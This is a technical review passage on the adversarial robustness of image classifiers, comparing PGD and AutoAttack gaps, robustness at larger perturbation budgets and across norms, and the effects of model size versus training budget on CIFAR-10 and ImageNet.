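CIFAR-10 allows a sharper test, since researchers usually run both attacks on all 10,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues tested two wide ResNets trained with the same recipe and source of web images. WRN-28-10 scored 64.08% under PGD-40 and 62.80% under AutoAttack, and WRN-70-16 scored 67.16% and 65.88%. Both gaps are 1.28 points. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is about 0.16 points, so a sevenfold increase in parameters is unlikely to have narrowed the gap by more than 0.3 points. AutoAttack broke 2.0% of the images that survived PGD-40 on the smaller model and 1.9% on the larger.

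Without the web images, the gap was 0.87 points for WRN-34-20 and 1.02 for the larger WRN-70-16. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gap between PGD and a combination of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and MultiTargeted was 3.34 points for WRN-28-10 and 3.10 for the larger WRN-34-20. An older recipe gave WRN-28-10 a gap of 7.74 points on SVHN, so the better recipe reduced the gap by 4.40 points, while the larger network reduced it by only another 0.24.

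Transformers on CIFAR-10 have larger gaps and a less regular pattern. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained ten networks, all pretrained on clean ImageNet images, for 40 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255. The networks included ViT, Swin and two ViT variants, DeiT and ConViT. They also tried a modified warm-up that weakens the training attack in the early epochs by dropping some of its gradients and masking parts of its perturbations.

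The table shows the gap, in points, between each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its accuracy under two other attacks, first PGD-100 with cross-entropy and then a 20-step attack on the margin (Carlini–Wagner) loss. The last column repeats the PGD-100 measurement for networks trained with the altered warm-up.

| Network | PGD-100 gap | Share broken | Margin-loss gap | PGD-100 gap, altered warm-up |
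|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 4.36 | 8.6% | 1.85 | 4.13 |
| ViT-B | 3.65 | 6.9% | 2.05 | 3.48 |
| DeiT-Ti | 4.34 | 9.0% | 1.78 | 4.16 |
| DeiT-S | 4.35 | 8.4% | 2.13 | 4.02 |
| ConViT-Ti | 3.96 | 11.8% | 1.22 | 4.13 |
| ConViT-S | 4.00 | 11.6% | 1.13 | 3.96 |
| ConViT-B | 4.50 | 11.6% | 1.42 | 3.72 |
| Swin-Ti | 3.77 | 7.9% | 1.76 | 3.31 |
| Swin-S | 3.44 | 7.1% | 1.68 | 3.49 |
| Swin-B | 2.99 | 6.0% | 1.33 | 3.69 |

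With the ordinary warm-up, the gap narrows with size for ViT and Swin, stays level for DeiT and widens for ConViT. The share of images that withstand PGD but fail under AutoAttack supports the hypothesis more strongly, since it falls with size for ViT, Swin and DeiT and barely changes for ConViT. ConViT's gap widens mostly because its larger network classifies more images correctly under PGD, which leaves more for AutoAttack to break.

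The altered warm-up reverses two of the trends. As the models get larger, ConViT's gap now narrows from 4.13 points to 3.72, and Swin's widens from 3.31 to 3.69. Each change is only about one and a half standard errors, so neither is conclusive on its own. ConViT's first results were also unusual because those networks had trained badly, reaching only 30% to 34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Still, a real effect of size should not change direction when the warm-up is adjusted.

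The attack in the margin-loss column avoids most of the handicap of cross-entropy, so the gap that remains comes mainly from PGD's weaker search. This remaining gap is slightly larger for ViT-B than for ViT-S, so the narrowing of the overall gap in ViTs seems to come entirely from cross-entropy becoming less of a handicap in the larger network. In Swin, the part of the gap due to cross-entropy and the part due to weaker search both shrink a little.

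### A large network with a very large gap

The strongest evidence against a general rule that the gap narrows in larger models is the WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and web images. This network is larger than any adversarially trained one in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues. MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) changes the training loss to treat misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The network's accuracy fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under the stronger suite of attacks, a gap of 10.45 points. The stronger attacks therefore succeeded on 14.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly under PGD-20.

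The TRADES network of the same size scored 67.16% under PGD-40 and 65.87% under the stronger suite. MART scored about 4 points higher than TRADES under PGD but 5 points lower under the stronger suite.

Gowal and colleagues call this an extreme case of MART's general tendency to mask gradients against weak attacks. Results from Mo and colleagues suggest that MART widens the gap in small networks too. Their three smallest transformers had gaps between PGD-100 and AutoAttack of 5.0 to 5.2 points when trained with MART and 3.3 to 4.0 with TRADES. For Swin-Ti, MART was ahead of TRADES under PGD-100 but behind it under AutoAttack. Large size did not prevent the masking, but Gowal and colleagues give no PGD-20 figure for a smaller MART network, so it is unclear whether size made the masking worse.

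Single-step training has a similar effect on a smaller network. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained with a one-step attack scored 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack succeeded on 17.3% of the images that had withstood PGD-50. The corresponding figure for Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 was 2.0%, though they used a different version of PGD.

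### Figures that do not make a gap

It is tempting to fill in the missing sizes by subtracting published numbers, and this goes wrong in several ways.

Bartoldson and colleagues mention that their PGD accuracies tend to be about one point above AutoAttack, compared with 4.6 points for ResNet-50. This difference doesn't establish that big, well-trained networks have small gaps. Their PGD-40 attacks the margin loss, and switching to that loss cuts the ViT-B gap of Mo and colleagues from 3.92 points under PGD-20 to 2.05. The one-point figure is also a rule of thumb from an earlier paper and covers all their networks at once, so it can't show whether the gap changes with size.

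The published figures for AdvXL's networks, the largest of all, can't be used to calculate the gap. The PGD-20 figure for ViT-H comes from before its final training stage and the AutoAttack figure from after it, so subtracting them would give a negative gap. There is therefore no direct published evidence about the gap for ImageNet models with 200 million to a billion parameters.

PGD and AutoAttack accuracies must also come from the same test images. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 55.8% for ConvNeXt-B, 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L, 56.2% for Swin-B and 59.6% for Swin-L. These appear to be Liu and colleagues' networks, probably tested on RobustBench's 5,000 images, and the figures are 1.0 to 2.7 points lower than those from the 1,000-image sample. Subtracting the survey's 59.6% from the PGD-100 accuracy of 63.9% would give Swin-L a gap of 4.3 points, but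 the gap on matched images is 1.6 points.

### Why the gap might shrink

One possible explanation for a smaller gap in larger models is that fewer images lie close to their decision boundaries. PGD probably fails most often on images that are only just vulnerable, where adversarial examples exist but are rare. Having fewer of these images would shrink the gap for a network of any size, even if PGD worked no better on it.

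The benchmark supports this in part. The accuracy a network loses between clean images and AutoAttack at 4/255 is a crude measure of how many images lie within the attack's reach. This loss falls by 22% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 (from 32.9 points to 25.7), while the PGD-to-AutoAttack gap falls by 37%. The two figures are 19% and 38% for ConvNeXt, 17% and 43% for Swin, and 7% and 34% for ViT. So the gap shrinks faster than the number of vulnerable images. The Swin-S recipes fit this account less well, because the basic recipe loses more accuracy to AutoAttack than the final one (25.2 points against 21.0) but has the smaller gap. Liu and colleagues also describe the robustness curves of related networks as parallel, which would mean that large networks have about as many images near the boundary as small ones.

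The effect of the training loss is much better documented. The loss used to generate adversarial training images can differ from the loss used to update the weights. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with six combinations of these losses, using only CIFAR-10 images, and then compared PGD-40 on the margin loss with their stronger suite of attacks.

| Weight update | Loss used by the training attack | PGD-40 | Stronger attacks | Gap (points) |
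|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Ordinary | Shift in probabilities | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| Ordinary | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| TRADES | Shift in probabilities | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

Among six networks of the same size trained on the same data, the gap ranges from 1.43 to 5.93 points. The network trained against margin-loss attacks has the best PGD-40 accuracy of the six but nearly the worst accuracy under the stronger attack suite. It seems to have learned to resist the particular attack used in its training, which is almost identical to PGD-40. Adding half a million web images left the gap for ordinary cross-entropy training almost unchanged, at 3.05 points, and raised the largest gap to 6.35.

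These differences between losses are several times larger than the narrowing of the gap from Swin-S to Swin-L. Size could still affect the gap within a fixed training recipe, and the ImageNet results make that fairly likely for cross-entropy PGD. But subtracting, say, four points from a small network's PGD accuracy and two from a large one's would give a badly wrong estimate of AutoAttack accuracy for a network trained with MART, feature denoising or a one-step attack. Even when the recipes match, a comparison of two sizes under PGD alone could be off by a point or two, which is about as much as doubling the size gains on ImageNet.

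## Robust accuracy at budgets larger than the training budget

The comparisons so far tested each network at the budget it was trained for. Two networks with the same robust accuracy at that budget can lose accuracy at different rates as the test budget grows. A robustness curve shows these rates by plotting robust accuracy against the test budget.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe an efficient way to draw such a curve. For each image, they look for the smallest budget at which the attack fools the classifier. If the attack succeeds at 8/255 but fails at 4/255, the search tries 6/255 next and keeps halving the interval. Let ε*<sub>i</sub> be the smallest successful budget for image i, or zero if the classifier already gets the clean image wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of the N test images that need more than ε:

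$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\varepsilon^*_i > \varepsilon\big]$$

The curve of robust accuracy against budget starts at clean accuracy and never rises. The drop between two budgets is the share of images that the attack first fools between them. The search assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, but a real one can occasionally fail at a larger budget, so a curve drawn this way may contain small errors.

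Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 classifiers and found that the more robust of two classifiers at one budget could be the less robust at another. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet results, the ResNet-152 with feature denoising is less robust than the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-152 at 4/255 but more robust at 8/255. The denoising model was trained at a larger budget, so the reversal is not due to model size.

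### Three claims about a larger network

The statement that larger networks are more robust to larger budgets can mean at least three things:

- **Higher accuracy:** the larger network classifies more images correctly at the larger budget.
- **Larger share kept:** the larger network keeps more of its own robust accuracy. The share kept is robust accuracy at the larger budget divided by robust accuracy at the training budget.
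- **Growing lead:** the larger network is further ahead, in percentage points, at the larger budget than at the training budget.

Invented numbers show how these can differ. Suppose a small network scores 50% at its training budget of 4/255 and 25% at 8/255, so it keeps half its accuracy. A larger network scores 60% at 4/255, a lead of 10 points. The table gives three possible results for the larger network at 8/255.

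| Larger network at 8/255 | Share kept | Lead at 8/255 | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 47% | 3 points | Higher accuracy only |
| 33% | 55% | 8 points | Higher accuracy and a larger share kept |
| 38% | 63% | 13 points | All three |

If the lead is d at the training budget and d′ at the larger one, and the smaller network keeps a share s, then the larger network keeps a larger share exactly when

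$$d' > s \cdot d$$

In the example, s · d is 5 points. Because s is less than 1, a larger network always keeps a larger share if its lead grows or stays the same, and it can keep a larger share even if it loses part of its lead.

One network's lead over another in robust accuracy cannot keep growing as the budget increases. Once the budget is large enough to turn every picture into the same grey, all networks can only guess, and the lead is about zero. Any claim that a lead grows with the budget therefore applies only to a particular range of budgets.

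Someone choosing between two finished networks only needs to know which has the higher accuracy. The share of accuracy kept matters for judging whether robustness learned at one budget carries over better to larger budgets when the network is larger.

### A measured curve for one ConvNeXt

Singh and colleagues give the most useful figures for a modern network. They ran AutoAttack at four budgets on an 88.8-million-parameter ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained at 4/255 on 224 × 224 images. They also varied the test image resolution without retraining. The table shows percent accuracy on 5,000 images and the share kept, calculated from those accuracies.

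| Test budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |
| Share kept from 4/255 to 8/255 | 56% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 49% |

At 224 pixels, the network keeps 78% of its robust accuracy when the budget grows by half from the training budget of 4/255, and 54% when it doubles. Each 2/255 increase from 0 to 8/255 lowers accuracy by slightly more than the last, with drops of 9.0, 10.8, 12.3 and 13.4 points. Accuracy does not fall abruptly past the training budget, and many images that the network classifies correctly at 4/255 are still classified correctly at somewhat larger budgets.

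Raising the input resolution from 224 to 320 pixels increases robust accuracy by half a point at 4/255 but reduces it by 2.5 points at 8/255. Singh and colleagues explain that a higher resolution gives the attack more values to change, and that this advantage grows with the budget until it outweighs the gain in clean accuracy. Two sizes of network tested at different resolutions could therefore differ by several points in the share of accuracy they keep at larger budgets, for reasons unrelated to size.

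These figures cover only one model size, so they cannot show whether a larger ConvNeXt keeps more of its robust accuracy at larger budgets. Singh and colleagues have released their models, including a ConvNeXt-T with the same stem. Running AutoAttack on it at 6/255 and 8/255 would provide the second size needed for the comparison without any new training.

### Families of networks on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues come closest to a full comparison of model sizes, with AutoAttack robustness curves for small, base and large versions of several model families. They print exact accuracies only at 4/255 and show the rest as plots, so readers can't calculate precisely what share of its accuracy each model keeps at larger budgets.

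The printed numbers do allow a comparison between clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the training budget. For each family, the table gives the lead of the largest adversarially trained network over the smallest, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack.

| Networks compared | Lead on clean images | Lead at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | 5.4 points | 12.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-L | 1.5 | 5.8 |
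| ViT-S and ViT-B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Swin-S and Swin-L | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| XCiT-S and XCiT-L | 1.3 | 6.5 |

The larger network's lead grows between budgets of zero and 4/255 in all five families. Liu and colleagues describe the accuracy curves of similar adversarially trained architectures as becoming parallel over the whole range of budgets. If the curves stay parallel beyond 4/255, the lead stops growing, but the larger network still keeps a larger share of its accuracy.

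If Swin-S and Swin-L both lost 25.7 points between 4/255 and 8/255, as Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B did, Swin-S would fall from 55.6% to 29.9%, keeping 54% of its accuracy, and Swin-L would fall from 62.3% to 36.6%, keeping 59%. With Swin-S at 29.9%, Swin-L's lead could shrink from 6.7 points to about 3.6 before the two models kept equal shares. The conclusion therefore allows a fair amount of error in the loose description of the plotted curves as "parallel". The larger model probably keeps a larger share of its accuracy up to about 8/255, though the evidence is a visual impression and not a measurement.

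Liu and colleagues also describe the curves for their different Swin-S training recipes as nearly parallel. A better recipe and a larger network both seem to shift the curve upwards without changing its slope much.

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), however, reports that wider networks were more accurate on clean images but had lower perturbation stability, on ImageNet as well as on smaller datasets. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not the label is correct. This result concerns the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack, not the further drop beyond the training budget, but there is little reason to expect a network that is less stable within its training budget to keep more of its accuracy beyond it.

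The AutoAttack figures from Liu and colleagues do not fit that result. Their ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy at 4/255, and their Wide-ResNet-50 keeps 56%. For the pair trained by Salman and colleagues, the figures are 56% and 59%. Training may explain some of the disagreement. The 2020 paper also reports that a WRN-34-10 gained robust accuracy when the weight on the robustness penalty in its loss was doubled from 6 to 12, so a wide network can lose stability because its training settings suit a narrower one.

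Two studies of convolutional networks include tests at 8/255, but with PGD. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested networks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 while looking for a more robust design. Most of its experiments changed the network's shape and held its size at about 26 million parameters. Making a ResNet-50 deeper and narrower raised clean accuracy by 1.15 points, and accuracy under ten-step PGD by 2.03 points at 2/255, 2.62 at 4/255 and 2.75 at 8/255. The gain under PGD grew with the budget even though the network was no larger.

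This pattern did not hold in Peng and colleagues' next comparison, between their two best combinations of depth and width. The deeper network was ahead by 0.10 points at both 2/255 and 4/255 but behind by 0.49 points at 8/255. They took this as a sign of unstable training. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found broadly similar trends at all three budgets on the full ImageNet validation set, but it too used AutoAttack only at 4/255. PGD can overestimate one network's robustness more than another's, so small differences under PGD at 8/255 are weak evidence.

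Djilani and colleagues ran black-box tests at 16/255, four times the usual budget, and found that the query attack TREMBA succeeded about half as often against Swin-L as against a ResNet-50. This is consistent with Swin-L still being more robust at that budget, but the two networks differ in more than size, and their accuracies could be much closer under a stronger attack.

### CIFAR-10 above 8/255

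Mądry and colleagues used PGD to test two of their 2017 networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, over a range of budgets. Each network was at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at its training budget. They note a sharp drop in accuracy just above the training budget for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. Their experiments with wider networks used a fixed budget, so they don't show how width affects accuracy across budgets.

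*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) puts numbers on similar curves, as a baseline for its own method of training at larger budgets:

| Network | Clean | At training budget | At a larger budget | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% at 16/255 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 1% at 32/255 | 2% |
| MNIST, trained at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% at 0.4 | 16% |

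(The same paper elsewhere gives 30% for an MNIST network in this position, which would be a share of about a third.)

On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget removed about two thirds of the robust accuracy, and doubling it again removed nearly all the rest. The MNIST network lost most of its accuracy when the budget grew by only a third. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can learn to ignore pixel changes up to a threshold. Such a defence should fail abruptly once the changes exceed that threshold.

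The CIFAR-10 figures are probably too high. Mądry and colleagues' network has the same clean accuracy and scores 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, well below 53%. An attack that overestimates accuracy by several points at 8/255 is likely to do so at 16/255 too.

The difference between the CIFAR-10 network's 34% and the ConvNeXt-B's 54% can't be attributed to the ConvNeXt-B's larger size. Both networks were tested at twice their training budget, but the datasets, resolutions and attacks differ, and the CIFAR-10 network's test budget of 16/255 allows twice as large a change to each color value as the ConvNeXt-B's 8/255.

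No published study appears to have tested wide ResNets of several sizes above 8/255 with a strong attack. Gowal et al., Debenedetti et al. and Bartoldson et al. varied size most carefully, but they report their main results at 8/255. Addepalli et al. tested WRN-34-10 networks at 16/255, but they used black-box attacks, and their own method trains for larger budgets. Testing at 16/255 is also difficult because some attacked CIFAR-10 images may no longer show their original class.

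The missing data reflect a general habit of testing at a single budget, typically 8/255, which *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes in many papers. That paper runs AutoAttack at four budgets, but the largest is 8/255.

### The billion-parameter network

Wang and colleagues tested ViT-H and ViT-g, the two largest AdvXL networks, only at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Neither appears to have a published ℓ∞ result at a larger budget. The only firm limit on ViT-g's robust accuracy at 8/255 is that it cannot be higher than the 71.0% it scores at 4/255.

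The ConvNeXt-B curve at 224 pixels suggests several ways to guess the missing figure, and they disagree widely:

| Assumption about ViT-g between 4/255 and 8/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Lead over ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the same share of its accuracy (54%) | 38% | 8 points |
| It loses the same number of points (25.7) | 45% | 15 points |
| It loses 1.3 times the points it lost up to 4/255, as ConvNeXt-B did | 54% | 24 points |

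ViT-g's lead is 14.9 points at 4/255 and would shrink, stay the same or grow at 8/255, depending on the assumption. ViT-g is still more accurate at 8/255 in all three cases, and only a very steep fall in its accuracy would change that.

ViT-g's accuracy falls by 12.9 points between clean images and its training budget of 4/255, compared with 19.8 points for ConvNeXt-B. The smaller drop favours the more optimistic guesses about larger budgets, because it means fewer of ViT-g's images lie close to a decision boundary. But ViT-g's final training stage used 336 × 336 images, and ConvNeXt-B kept a smaller share of its accuracy at high resolution. ConvNeXt-B had not trained at those resolutions, so it is unclear whether ViT-g would have the same problem.

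Even a measured robust accuracy for ViT-g would not separate the effect of model size from the effect of its much larger training set. Testing ViT-H at the same budgets would help more, because ViT-H and ViT-g share their training data and most of their training recipe.

### Attacks measured in other norms

A larger ℓ∞ budget raises the limit on changes to every pixel value by the same amount. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack exceeds the training limit by making bigger changes to fewer values. Singh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both test their ℓ∞-trained networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75.

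An ℓ2 budget of 2, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, changes each value by 1.3 brightness levels, well within the 4 levels allowed in training. But the same budget allows an attack to change about 1,000 values by 16 levels each, or four values across the entire range from 0 to 255. The ℓ1 budget allows an attack to change 75 values across the entire range.

Whether the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 attack is harder depends on the model. A ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues scores 33.2% against the ℓ∞ attack and 18.9% against the ℓ2 attack, while Singh and colleagues' ViT-S with a convolutional stem scores 48.1% against ℓ∞ and 50.4% against ℓ2. A high ℓ∞ score is therefore weak evidence of ℓ2 robustness.

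The next table shows how many points a larger network gains under AutoAttack in each norm. The networks in each row share most of their training recipe, and all were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The ConvNeXts and ViTs are Singh and colleagues' networks after 50 passes through the data.

| Networks compared | Increase in parameters | ℓ∞ gain | ℓ2 gain | ℓ1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
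| ConvNeXt-T to B, convolutional stem | 3.1 times | 6.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T to B, patch stem | 3.1 times | 7.8 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| ViT-S to B, convolutional stem | 3.8 times | 8.6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| ViT-S to B, patch stem | 3.9 times | 10.8 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| XCiT-S to L | 4.0 times | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| RobArch-S to L | 4.0 times | 4.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50 | 2.8 times | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

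Every larger network gains at least 4.8 points against the attack it trained on, but the change against other attacks ranges from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 17 points. With a convolutional stem, ConvNeXt's ℓ2 accuracy barely changes as the network grows. After the longer training runs, it is 48.4% for ConvNeXt-T and 49.1% for ConvNeXt-B, while ℓ∞ accuracy rises from 49.5% to 56.1%. In similar runs, ViT's ℓ2 accuracy rises from 50.4% to 56.3%.

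Adding a convolutional stem raises ℓ2 accuracy by 9.7 points for ConvNeXt-T, 7.0 for ConvNeXt-S and 1.5 for ConvNeXt-B. A larger network and a convolutional stem seem to fix some of the same weakness, so the benefit of size looks much smaller when the stem is present. Singh and colleagues do not know why the stem helps so much against attacks not used in training.

Other parts of the training recipe can raise robust accuracy in one norm while lowering it in another. Heavy augmentation raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T without the convolutional stem by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points. Which architecture is more robust can also depend on the norm. Singh and colleagues' best two-step ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points ahead of the matching ViT-B in ℓ∞ accuracy but 7.2 points behind in ℓ2 accuracy.

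Liu and colleagues used a much smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and within each family the larger networks scored at least as high as the smaller ones. ConvNeXt's robust accuracy rose from 71.4% for S and B to 73.7% for L, Swin's from 71.6% to 74.7%, and ViT's from 63.6% for S to 69.5% for B. At such a small budget, the networks rank mostly as they do on clean images. ConvNeXt-S, for example, keeps 92% of its clean accuracy.

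### Why resolution matters more for ℓ2 and ℓ1

In Wang and colleagues' comparison table, testing Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L at 320 × 320 pixels instead of 224 × 224 raises its ℓ∞ accuracy by only 1.7 points, but its ℓ2 accuracy rises from 47.0% to 56.2% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with convolutional stems, no increase in model size raised either ℓ2 or ℓ1 accuracy by as much.

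Most of this improvement probably comes from a weaker test. If an image and its adversarial perturbation are both enlarged to twice their width and height, each value in the perturbation appears about four times. The largest single change stays the same, so the ℓ∞ norm does too. The sum of squared changes quadruples, which doubles the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ1 norm quadruples. The enlarged perturbation looks the same but may no longer fit the ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget.

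In general, for an image with d values, an ℓ2 budget of ε₂ spread evenly allows a change per value of

$$\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The square root of d, the number of input values, grows by a factor of 1.43 between 224 and 320 pixels, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 at 320 pixels is about as strong per value as a budget of 1.4 at 224 pixels. For ℓ1, the change per value is the budget divided by d, so a budget of 75 at 320 pixels corresponds to about 37 at 224 pixels.

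Singh and colleagues tested this by increasing the ℓ2 budget in proportion to image width, which keeps the change per value constant. The gains from higher resolution then became marginal, although networks with a convolutional stem held their accuracy well even on much larger images. While a fixed budget makes the test easier at high resolution, scaling the budget makes it harder in at least one respect. At 320 pixels, the budget rises from 2 to about 2.9, which lets an attack change eight values across the full range instead of four.

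The same problem affects AdvXL's records. ViT-g reaches 70.4% against the ℓ2 attack and 46.7% against the ℓ1 attack. The previous bests in Wang and colleagues' table, 56.2% and 33.8%, came from the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels. If ViT-g was tested at 336 pixels, the size of its last training images, the two tests are almost equally strong per value, and resolution explains little of the difference.

ViT-g has an advantage over networks tested at 224 pixels because its ℓ2 budget of 2 is equivalent to only about 1.3 at their resolution. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B, with 87 million parameters, scored 56.3% on the harder version of the test, matching the ConvNeXt-L, which had more than twice as many parameters and used larger images. Some of ViT-g's lead over the ConvNeXt-L may therefore come from its ViT architecture.

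The comparison with ViT-H is again cleaner. ViT-H scores 69.8% against the ℓ2 attack and 46.0% against the ℓ1 attack. ViT-g has 60% more parameters and scores 0.6 and 0.7 points higher, or about 30 and 35 more images out of the 5,000 tested.

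## Training at a larger budget compared with enlarging the model

Someone who expects attacks of 8/255 can train at that budget instead of relying on robustness learned at 4/255. Both a larger training budget and a larger network can raise accuracy under large attacks. A larger network usually also raises accuracy under small attacks, but a larger training budget usually lowers it.

### ImageNet networks tested at 8/255

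Singh and colleagues took networks they had trained at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. They compared these with networks that other groups had trained at 8/255 from the start. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255. It also includes their ConvNeXt-B without the extra training.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 |
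|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 8/255 | 54.9 | 19.7 |
| XCiT-S | 26 | 8/255 | 63.5 | 25.0 |
| XCiT-L | 104 | 8/255 | 69.2 | 28.7 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23 | 4/255, then 8/255 | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 | 4/255, then 8/255 | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 | 4/255 only | 75.9 | 30.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 | 4/255, then 8/255 | 71.7 | 33.2 |

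XCiT-L is the largest network in the table and was trained at the test budget, yet it scores 1.7 points below a ConvNeXt-B trained at no more than 4/255. ConvNeXt-T also scores higher than XCiT-L, with just over a quarter of its parameters. Architecture and training recipe therefore mattered more than size or training budget.

Within one family, larger models still do better. After the extra training, ConvNeXt-B beats ConvNeXt-T by 3.6 points at 8/255 and by 3.1 points on clean images. The extra training raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 2.8 points at 8/255 but lowered it by 4.2 points on clean images. However, it took much less computation than enlarging the model. The 25 extra passes added about a tenth to ConvNeXt-B's original 250, while each pass takes about three and a half times as much computation with ConvNeXt-B as with ConvNeXt-T.

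The ConvNeXt-B trained only at 4/255 is also about as robust at 8/255 as the ConvNeXt-T trained at 8/255, and it is 7.3 points more accurate on clean images. A network three times the size can therefore make up for not training at the larger budget, at least when that budget is only twice the training budget.

### Changing size and training budget separately

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, at a range of budgets up to 12/255. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, less than a third as many as WRN-28-10. The table gives percent accuracy under PGD-20 for two of the training budgets.

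| Test budget | ResNet-18, trained at 8/255 | WRN-28-10, trained at 8/255 | ResNet-18, trained at 12/255 | WRN-28-10, trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 2/255 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| 4/255 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| 6/255 | 58.6 | 62.9 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| 8/255 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 54.7 |
| 10/255 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 12/255 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 39.3 | 42.1 |

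Replacing the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 with the WRN-28-10 raises accuracy by 2.5 to 5.0 points at every test budget from 2/255 to 12/255. Training the ResNet-18 at 12/255 instead lowers accuracy by 5.7 points at 2/255 and 3.3 at 4/255, makes almost no difference at 6/255, and raises it by 3.8 points at 8/255 and 8.1 at 12/255. The larger network is better at test budgets up to 8/255, and the larger training budget is better from 10/255.

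The gains from training at a larger budget and from enlarging the model overlap. At 8/255 the separate gains add up to 8.7 points, but the WRN-28-10 trained at 12/255, which combines both changes, is only 5.9 points ahead of the original ResNet-18.

The networks trained at 8/255 were also tested at two larger budgets, 10/255 and 12/255. WRN-28-10 leads ResNet-18 by 5.0 points at both 8/255 and 10/255, and by 4.8 at 12/255. Between 8/255 and 12/255, WRN-28-10 keeps 67% of its accuracy and ResNet-18 keeps 64%. This small advantage for the larger network was measured with a weak attack, and the two networks differ in design as well as size.

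The clean accuracies of the networks trained at 12/255 look doubtful. ResNet-18 loses 12.5 points as the attack budget rises from 0 to 2/255 and only 5.8 over the next 2/255, whereas accuracy normally falls slowly at first. Other work finds that training at 12/255 reduces clean accuracy by much more than the table shows, so the reported values are probably too high.

### Training slightly above the test budget

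The best training budget in these experiments was usually above the test budget. Against attacks of 4/255, ResNet-18 did best when trained at 8/255 and WRN-28-10 at 6/255. Against attacks of 8/255, WRN-28-10 scored 53.7% when trained at 8/255, 55.8% at 10/255 and 54.7% at 12/255. Sridhar and colleagues recommend raising the training budget until validation error gets worse, which they call overdesigning.

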